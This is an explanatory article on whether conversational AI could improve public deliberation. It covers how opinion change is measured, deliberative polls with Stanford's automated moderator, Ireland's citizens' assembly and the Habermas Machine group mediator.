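# Could conversational AI improve or degrade public deliberation at scale?

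## What public deliberation is and how changes of opinion are measured

Public deliberation is the process in which citizens form judgments on public questions by weighing reasons and evidence, including those of people who disagree with them. It happens in town meetings, citizens' assemblies, newspaper columns and arguments at work. In the 2020s, some of it has moved into conversations with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a written conversation, and with chatbots built on them. Campaigns and researchers use these systems to persuade voters, and some public bodies use them to inform citizens or help divided groups find common ground. Experiments can show how much such conversations change opinions, but whether a change is an improvement depends on the purpose of deliberation.

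### Deliberation and persuasion

James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, offers a definition of deliberation that researchers can test. In *Deliberative Democracy*, he says people deliberate when they form their views with good information, discuss in good faith, and hear a fair account of the arguments on each side. *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, Moscrop's (2025) interview with Fishkin, adds that participants meet as moral equals and stay open to changing their minds.

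The philosopher Cristina Lafont describes a more demanding ideal, in which citizens owe one another a justification for the laws that bind them all, based on reasons everyone could reasonably accept. On this view, deliberation can matter even when it changes no one's opinion, because people who have heard a law justified relate to it differently from people who merely lost a vote.

Persuasion aims at a conclusion that the persuader has chosen in advance. Participants in a deliberation also try to persuade each other, because they argue for what they believe, but the organiser has no target. In a deliberative poll, for example, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, discusses balanced material and answers the survey again. A campaign succeeds when opinion moves toward its side, but the organisers of a deliberative poll don't count a swing in either direction as success. A large change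 of opinion therefore doesn't show by itself that a deliberation went well, and it still has to be explained.

### Five tests, and a case where they conflict

Five tests follow from these ideas, and a conversation may do well on some while doing badly on others.

1. Accurate information: people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Researchers can set a factual quiz, or check the claims that came up in the conversation.
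2. Balanced reasons: people meet the good arguments on each side, including the ones that count against their own view.
3. Freedom from manipulation: people know who or what is addressing them and to what end, and they change their minds for reasons they could inspect. A persuader who hides its identity fails here even if every claim it makes is true.
4. Equal voice: each person's view gets the same consideration, whether or not that person has spare time, confidence or a gift for writing.
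5. Less hostility or distance between camps: opponents think better of one another, or their positions move closer together.

Hostility between people and distance between their opinions need separate measures, because people can like each other and still disagree. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, use "affective polarization" for the gap between a person's feelings about their own party and about the other one, and "issue polarization" for how closely a person's opinions follow the party line. A smaller distance between opinions is not always an improvement, since two camps may converge on something false.

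An experiment with an AI mediator shows that tests of good deliberation can conflict. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models that researchers at Google DeepMind helped to build, reads the written opinions of a small group and drafts statements that all its members might accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that groups were less divided after using it. The system's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after participants criticised them, the revised statements tended to give minorities more than their proportional share. This fails a strict standard of equal voice, though someone who worries about majorities overriding minorities may consider it a merit, and no experiment can settle which judgment is right.

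### Why scale is the hard part

Fishkin has long argued that three democratic goals conflict: mass participation, political equality (everyone's view counts the same) and deliberation. Fishkin calls this a trilemma because familiar institutions achieve two of the goals but not the third. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each failure. A national election lets nearly everybody take part and counts every vote equally, but it doesn't require voters to think the question through. An open online forum lets anyone join and argue at length, but organised interests or people with better access can dominate it. A deliberative poll achieves equality and careful thought, but it is hard to extend beyond a small sample.

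Part of the difficulty is that voters gain very little from hours of study, since one vote among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) find the same tension in American history, where primaries, referendums and the direct election of senators gave ordinary citizens a more equal say but diminished deliberation, because most citizens have not studied the matters they now decide. Random samples solve this problem only for the people in the sample. Lafont quotes Fishkin's own remark that a few hundred people speaking for the nation differ from the entire citizenry speaking for itself.

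The other part is labour, since a country that wanted fifty million adults to talk in groups of ten would need people to run five million groups. AI could do some of this work faster. The Habermas Machine produced its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But Tessler and colleagues did not include gathering opinions or running live discussions in their analysis, and these also take time and staff. Automated conversation is equally useful to someone who wants to promote a particular conclusion. A single model may also omit the same good argument from millions of conversations, whereas human moderators differ in what they overlook.

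### How an experiment measures a change of opinion

Suppose people talk to a chatbot about immigration and their views shift. The chatbot may have caused the shift, but so may the evening news or answering the same question twice. To separate these causes, researchers randomly assign people to either the treatment, in this case talking to the chatbot, or a control group. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment.

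*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports a set of large British experiments, shows the usual procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage-point scale, talked with an LLM and rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus that in the control group.

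If the control group does nothing, the difference between the groups may partly reflect the pleasure or boredom of chatting with a machine. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment on hostility between American parties, therefore had its control group chat about cats and dogs. In advertising studies, the equivalent is a placebo advertisement.

In an invented example, 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the other half, the control group, talk to it about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 48. The first group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50, so the effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. Comparing the first group's ratings before and after would have given 10 points, because it would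 have included the 2 points of drift that also occurred in the control group.

A month later the researchers ask everyone again. The treatment group now averages 55 and the control group 52, so 3 points of the effect remain. Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one, which here is 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%.

An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Retention can also be misleading, because some participants never answer the second survey. If the 1,200 who did answer had shown an immediate effect of only 6 points, retention would be 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, and the 38% would come from comparing different sets of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) avoids this problem by recalculating the immediate effect among the participants who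 came back.

The measured change in opinion also depends on how long researchers wait before the follow-up survey. In *Synthetic Contact*, a five-minute chat with a bot standing in for the other party raised warmth towards that party by 9.75 points more than a chat about cats and dogs, but most of the gain disappeared within a week. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives two explanations for such fading. People may forget what they heard, or they may never have changed their minds and only gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted while the pressure to please them was fresh. A follow-up survey cannot fully separate the two, but an effect that remains after a month is harder to attribute to a wish to please the researchers.

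None of these numbers measures the quality of deliberation. A chatbot that persuades people of a falsehood can score the same 8 points and 38% as one that corrects it, so the five tests need separate measurements.

### What broadcast persuasion achieves

Broadcast persuasion, in which many people receive the same message, is the natural comparison for conversation, and its average effects are small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, while the control group watched one for car insurance. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, which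 was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little with who sponsored the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised, or which party the viewer supported.

The largest estimate from a single weekly experiment in the series was 0.432 scale points, almost nine times the average, according to the later *Errata*. Most of the variation between experiments is what chance produces in samples of one or two thousand people, which is a good reason to distrust any striking result from a single experiment, whether it tests an advertisement or a chatbot.

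Those participants saw the advertisement as part of a survey. Estimates are lower still in field experiments, which reach people in ordinary life. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate in general elections. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. They note two exceptions. Campaigns can persuade voters when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in identifying voters who might change their minds. Campaigning long before election day can also have an effect when researchers measure it immediately, but that effect decays.

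The newest large estimate is consistent with these findings. Allcott and colleagues had all political advertisements removed from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinion of the candidates. The study is stronger evidence about how campaigns used advertising than about what advertising could do, because most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters and only about a quarter aimed to persuade. The advertisements may also have had effects that were too small to detect but still large enough to justify their cost.

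When broadcast messages do change opinions, the change can disappear within a week. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment from early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. The campaign of the incumbent, Rick Perry, agreed to randomly assign the launch dates and volumes of about $2 million of television advertising across media markets, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, puts Perry's average gain at 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran. The effect in the following week was −0.17, effectively zero. Gerber and colleagues infer that the advertisements briefly brought favourable thoughts to voters' minds but added little to any lasting judgment of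 the candidate.

Advertisements about issues fared no better. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, Kalla and Broockman (2021) randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of television advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The average household was exposed to the advertisements about 20 times, according to Khan's *Interest Groups and TV Ads*. Three of the four advertisements barely changed opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day of the last broadcast. Viewers did learn from one advertisement that undocumented immigrants pay taxes, but their attitudes to immigration didn't change. By the criterion of accurate information, that advertisement did some good, which a study of attitudes alone would have missed.

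The effects of one-way messages do not always fade this quickly. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading an opinion piece shifted views on its subject by about 0.5 on a 7-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, and that the shift lasted at least a month. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed people a three-minute video in which a teacher argues for letting undocumented students pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Support for such policies rose by nearly 9 points out of 100, and more than half of the gain remained five weeks later. A full argument that gives reasons or tells a personal story may have a longer-lasting effect than a thirty-second advertisement. But these were also survey experiments, with people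 who had agreed to read or watch.

That difference is easy to overlook when comparing AI with political advertising. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare a shift of 2 to 3 points after a chatbot conversation, a third of which remained after a month, with the shift of less than one point they consider realistic for political advertising. The chatbot figure comes from study participants, while the advertising figure rests partly on field experiments, in which many of the intended audience never pay attention to the message. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate steps, since a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Effects can be much smaller in the field than in survey experiments. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust in elections* describes a field experiment during the 2024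 US election in which messages meant to build confidence in the vote did not change the general confidence of conservative Texans, although similar messages had produced large gains in recent survey experiments.

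## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, with human and automated moderators

Deliberative polls, which take a weekend, and citizens' assemblies, which take several, bring together a random sample of citizens to study a public question. They provide some of the best evidence on how discussion affects opinion under good conditions. Researchers at Stanford University have replaced the human moderators in some deliberative polls with software.

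### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time, balanced information and a chance to talk it over. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in five steps.

1. The organisers write a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy.
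2. They survey a random sample of the population before anyone in it has seen the briefing. Where possible, a control group answers the same questions.
3. The participants meet, usually over a long weekend, in small groups to which the organisers assign them at random. A moderator tries to get each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and hears the answers in a plenary session.
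5. Everyone answers the original questionnaire again, in private.

Participants never vote or raise their hands. This is meant to prevent what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein argues that this happens because like-minded people hear a lopsided supply of arguments and because they adjust their views to keep in step with each other. Random groups and a balanced briefing should weaken the first cause, and private answers should weaken the second. Discussion also seems necessary for opinions to change. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

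### A citizens' assembly in Ireland

A citizens' assembly also starts from a random sample, but it ends in a vote because its purpose is to give a parliament or government a collective recommendation. In July 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, approved an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, Mary Laffoy. The first of its five topics was the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which prohibited abortion in almost all circumstances. Laffoy told an Oireachtas committee (2017) that a polling company had recruited members to match the census in age, gender, social class and region. Members also had to be on the electoral register, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026).

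The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They began with the existing law and how doctors applied it. They then told the chair what else they wanted to know, and later sessions covered rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and the experience of Irish women who had travelled to the United Kingdom for an abortion. Laffoy chose speakers who could give impartial information, except on ethics, where members heard a pro-life and a pro-choice case. On the fourth weekend they heard from six women affected by the amendment and questioned 17 advocacy and other groups. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions, and members set aside time to discuss a random sample of them.

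Members also talked at round tables with facilitators. The assembly's rules, listed on its *About the 2016 – 2018 Citizens' Assembly* page, required live broadcasts of the plenary sessions and secret ballots. Anyone who contacted a member privately to influence their views lost the right to take part.

The members voted in four stages, and the result of each ballot determined the next question. Of those voting, 87% opposed keeping the provision in full, 56% wanted to replace or amend it, and 57% wanted the new text to leave abortion law to parliament. In the final ballot, 64% said that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, and members also voted on time limits.

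These ballots record the members' final views but not how much those views had changed, so they can't show what effect the deliberation had. The process was also expensive, costing about €1.5 million for all five topics, excluding salaries, or some €15,000 per member, although the members received only expenses.

### America in One Room

A deliberative poll is better suited to measuring change, because it surveys participants before and after they deliberate and often includes a control group. The best known recent example, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. The 523 registered voters who completed it discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy over a long weekend, in groups of about 13 with human moderators. A control group of 844 only answered the questionnaires.

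Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that most Republicans with an opinion were on one side and most Democrats on the other, and at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme answer. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20 proposals, the parties had either moved significantly closer relative to the control group or ended up on the same side. The average ratings for five of the proposals show how much the shifts varied.

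| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
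| Commit to a Green New Deal | 3.50 → 2.96 | 8.10 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell by 23 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This was one of the largest shifts in the study, but the control group hardly moved on any of the policy questions. By comparison, the average campaign advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments moved opinion of a candidate by about 1.2 points on the same scale.

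The parties could draw closer even when both moved in the same direction. On refugees, both became more welcoming, and the gap narrowed because Republicans started out less welcoming and moved more. On the minimum wage and the bond for newborns, both became more sceptical and Democrats moved more. Each party moved towards the other's position on some subjects, which makes it less likely that the organisers had biased the whole event towards one of them, though it doesn't prove that the briefing on each subject was fair.

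Hostility between the parties also fell. By the end of the weekend, Democrats' ratings of Republicans had risen 13 points on a 100-point scale and Republicans' ratings of Democrats had risen 14, while ratings in the control group barely changed. Participants who had given the most extreme policy answers warmed the most, but they had also started with the coldest ratings and so had the most room to rise. Some of these subgroups were tiny, and the largest gain, 24 points, comes from ten Republicans.

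### What remained a year later

The changes in policy opinion mostly didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and asked the questions again in July 2020. After ten months the participants had moved most of the way back, and compared with the control group the remaining effect "washed out", so retention was about zero. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, since a government can act on a considered judgment while it is fresh. They accept that it does matter to anyone who hopes deliberation will change how a society conducts its politics.

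In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by a surprising 28.2 among the participants. The researchers attribute this gap to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were also better at naming the party that controlled each chamber of Congress. They had not improved on those questions right after the weekend, so they must have learned the answers later on their own.

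To test this explanation, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. If taking part changes the intermediate step by an amount *a*, and each unit of that step changes the vote by *b*, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. The shift in participants' policy views over the weekend raised their probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, and by about 6 points among people who started slightly left of centre. Attention to the campaign, confidence and knowledge had an indirect effect on whether people intended to vote, but no significant indirect effect on whether they intended to vote for Biden.

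This leaves most of the gap unexplained. The 24.4-point difference between the two leads equals about 12 points in Biden's share of the vote, six times the indirect effect of the policy shift. Part of the gap may have existed before anyone went to Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues show that dropout from the later surveys didn't alter the balance between the groups in age, education, party and similar traits. They also built a model of voting from the control group's initial characteristics. It predicted the participants' intentions well, except among people slightly left of centre, who favoured Biden more than predicted. But the participants had agreed to give up a weekend and travel across the country to talk politics, while the control group had agreed to fill in questionnaires. Statistical adjustment corrects only for measured differences, so the gap between leads of 28.2 and 3.8 points is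 a poor estimate of the weekend's effect on voting.

### Software as moderator

Alice Siu, who organises deliberative polls with Fishkin, says in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) that training thousands of human moderators would be too hard. She and Fishkin therefore worked with Stanford engineers on a video-meeting platform with an automated moderator.

Participants who want to speak press a button and join a visible queue. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the next person begins. The software prompts people who have said little and takes the group through a timed agenda of proposals, with arguments for and against each. It also transcribes speech and runs the text through a program that scores its offensiveness. If the score passes a threshold, the software privately polls the other members on whether the remark was offensive, and if most say yes,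 it mutes the speaker for a few minutes. It also helps the group write and rank its questions for the experts.

The software works very little like a chatbot, since it doesn't answer questions about the subject or argue for anything. Its makers call it "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-facilitated" because the group makes the important decisions itself. Members vote on whether they have covered the arguments on both sides and whether to move to the next proposal. This also limits the software's power to steer opinion, which matters for freedom from manipulation. Influence over content lies with the people who write the briefing and choose the experts, as in a poll with human moderators.

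Ashish Goel, one of the engineers, concedes that a chatbot cannot read body language or sense unspoken tensions in a room. It can, however, send every participant a private message at once. Participants' ratings of the platform have been at least as high as ratings of human moderators in other projects, although satisfaction is a weak test of whether everyone had an equal voice. In a 2021 poll that used the platform at 38 American colleges, an average of 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026), even though the queue and the nudges gave everyone the opportunity to speak.

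### The climate and energy poll of 2021

Stanford's largest American test of the automated moderator took place in late summer 2021. A nationally representative sample of 962 people discussed climate and energy policy online in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. Participants' opinions changed significantly from their own earlier answers on 66 of the 72 policy questions. The researchers also report a stricter comparison with the control group for the 27 most polarised questions, and found significant changes on 22 of them.

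Almost all the movement was towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. The parties came closer together mainly because Republicans moved towards positions that Democrats already held.

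The shift in opinion could have happened because the briefing or the experts favoured one side, although the organisers say that they had no preferred outcome and balanced both. It could also have happened because one side had better evidence. In support of this second explanation, participants became more likely to accept four factual statements about climate change, and those who had been most opposed to climate action changed most. Participants also became more worried about the environment, which was also associated with greater support for action, but worry is a response to facts rather than knowledge of them, so it cannot show that people were better informed. All 104 groups used the same materials, so a good argument left out of the briefing could have been missing from almost every discussion. An independent check of the materials would be better evidence of their balance than the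 size or direction of the shift.

The poll also had no comparison group with human moderators. It shows that people change their minds when software moderates a deliberative poll, but not whether they do so as much, or for the same reasons, as they would with a human moderator.

In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, the researchers surveyed both groups again. Taking part a year earlier had no strong effect of its own on whether people wanted Democrats to control Congress, but among participants, that preference was strongly linked to how important they considered climate to their vote. In the control group, people who considered climate important were hardly more likely than others to want a Democratic Congress. Of the people who gave climate the highest importance, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to favour the Democrats, and of those who gave it no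 importance, they were 23% less likely.

This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of taking part depends on another characteristic. The poll seems to have drawn some people towards the Democrats and pushed others away, rather than simply winning the party votes. The researchers interpret the pattern as evidence of more deliberative voting, in which people match their vote to their priorities. They repeated the analysis for crime and democracy, which the groups had not discussed, and found no such difference between participants and controls.

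Two features of the analysis weaken that interpretation. The outcome was a preference stated in a survey, not a vote. People also rated the importance of climate after the deliberation, and the deliberation may have changed who rated it highly. A participant and a control with the same rating may therefore have been different kinds of voter beforehand.

### Opinion mixing in 32 countries

Both American polls brought the parties closer together, but deliberation does not always reduce polarisation. Goyal and colleagues mention a review of eighty studies, about half of which reported an increase and half a decrease. Their own data come mainly from two large polls that Stanford and Meta ran on the Stanford platform. In the first, in 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and 6,101 others served as controls.

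The researchers first looked at variance, or how widely opinions spread around their average. Among the participants, variance fell on 43 of the 71 questions (61%) and rose on the other 28. In the control group, it fell on all but two questions. Answering the same survey twice apparently makes people's answers more alike, and deliberation sometimes reverses this. In the second poll, on generative AI in 2023, variance rose on only 4 of 44 questions.

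Variance can miss a good deal of what happens in a discussion. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they finish at 4, 5 and 6, each keeps the same place in the order and the group has simply drawn together. If they finish at 5, 4 and 6, the spread is identical, but Ann now likes the proposal more than Ben does. Goyal and colleagues call this reordering opinion mixing and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of people:

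τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

In the first case all three pairs keep their order, so τ is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. In the second, one pair swaps, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. A lower τ means more mixing.

In the 2022 poll the median τ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 among controls, and it was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions. The researchers take this as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together towards the average. The difference is small, though. The controls' τ was already low, so most of the reordering happened without deliberation, perhaps because many people had no settled opinion about virtual worlds. Reordering is also not evidence of good deliberation, since people who have misunderstood the briefing will change places too.

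The transcripts of the 2021 college poll give some idea of what persuades people in these groups. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups that spoke more favourably of it, including among members who only listened. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, while new ideas made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that moderators should encourage people to give reasons. But the model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote can persuade without being a good reason. The poll also had no control group, and people who were already changing their minds may have spoken in line with their new views.

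### The people outside the room

Lafont objects to all such bodies because the rest of the public has not deliberated. If the participants change their minds, their conclusions will differ from what most citizens still think, and those citizens have no particular reason to accept the conclusions. The objection becomes stronger the better the deliberation works, because larger changes of opinion widen the gap between the participants and everyone else.

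One of Fishkin's three replies is that a deliberative poll's result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, since the sample resembles the public. This makes the poll useful as advice, but it does not satisfy Lafont's demand that citizens justify laws to one another, because someone outside the sample who would have agreed after a weekend of study has still not heard the argument.

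Fishkin also suggests that news coverage could carry the participants' conclusions and reasons to everyone else. Ireland looks like a success of this kind. According to the Council of Europe, a parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and recommended a referendum in December 2017. In May 2018, voters removed the Eighth Amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%. The OECD's *The Irish Citizens Assembly* compares that result with a 64% vote in the assembly, but that vote was on a different question, whether abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons.

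Even an exact match would not show that the assembly had changed the public's mind, because a referendum has no control group. David Farrell, a political scientist who studied the assembly, says in The Irish Times' *The Citizens’ Assembly* that its value was in showing politicians that the public had already become much more liberal. On this account, the assembly mattered because it gave politicians information and confidence, even if it persuaded no voters. Fishkin and his colleagues themselves expect that hearing about other people's deliberations will often do little on highly polarised issues.

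The third reply is to bring the public into the discussion. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, when the whole country would meet in small groups before a presidential election. Automated moderation would remove the need for a huge number of human moderators, and in principle the Stanford platform can run any number of groups at once. The 2022 poll reached 2,069 groups, a small fraction of the millions a national discussion would need.

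Running more groups would not by itself motivate people to participate. Participants in the 32-country poll had accepted an invitation and were paid for their time. Fishkin and colleagues argue that people take a deliberative poll seriously partly because each has one voice among a few hundred in the poll, or a dozen in a small group. In a national deliberation, each participant would still have influence in the small group but almost none on the national result. If attendance were voluntary, it would probably attract the people with the most time and the strongest interest in politics, and the exercise would lose the equality that random selection provides.

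## The Habermas Machine and other AI mediators for groups

An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine drafts joint statements for a group, whereas the automated moderator on Stanford's platform leaves the content of a discussion to the participants. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) after experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

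### How the system writes a group statement

The members of a group, usually five people, write to the system in private and never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member writes a paragraph on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", usually giving an opinion and some reasons.
2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
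3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, to decide which statements to show the group.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts and selects new statements in light of the critiques, the members rank these too, and finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

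In an invented example, three people discuss the voting age and the first model has written three statements. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | A | B | C |
| Femi | C | B | A |
| Grace | B | A | C |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie, but the Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Only Ella prefers A to B, and only Femi prefers C to B, so B wins both contests by 2 to 1 and goes to the group. Femi might then complain that B leaves out doubts about the maturity of 16-year-olds, and the next drafts would be meant to include that point.

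Sometimes the pairwise contests form a loop. Suppose that in a group of nine, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method counts indirect wins through a chain of contests, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A comes first. The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its support, which is useful when a language model writes dozens of similar drafts.

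### What the experiments found

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the group's opinions.

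The critiques made a difference. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may simply prefer a later version they have worked on, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this with a group agreement score, the percentage of members on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the proportion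 of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, without any mediation. The mediation seems to matter, then, but the mediator may not need to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The researchers asked for people's positions only immediately before and after the session, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted.

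To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software to convert each opinion and statement into numbers and place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But members' own views tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

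The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way, which the researchers take as evidence that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. But this test compares groups with one another, so it would have trouble detecting a slant shared by all the statements.

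The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of an ordinary one, and the system doesn't check facts, so a false belief that members share can end up in their statement. Participants often reported learning about the issue, but self-reports are weaker evidence of learning than a factual quiz.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers have misread Habermas. Habermas wants people to be open to agreement when they argue, but does not require them to reach it and even describes consensus as "unattainable". A good deliberation may reveal that two positions are irreconcilable, but that outcome counts as a failure for a system built to produce joint statements. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of AI-generated agreement.

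A related complaint is that participants only write twice and evaluate twice, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The system passes on the substance of other people's views, but nobody has to answer them, which is a serious omission by Lafont's standard of mutual justification.

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues describe common ground more modestly, as the propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation. On this view, a statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would prepare the group for a vote or a negotiation. This is a good reply to the charge that a mediator has to hide disagreement, but a less convincing defence of the 2024 version. The researchers trained that version to maximise endorsement, and a statement can win endorsement by avoiding the hard part of a question. *The Deliberative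 Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) adds that high rankings show that people found a statement acceptable, but not that they reasoned their way to it.

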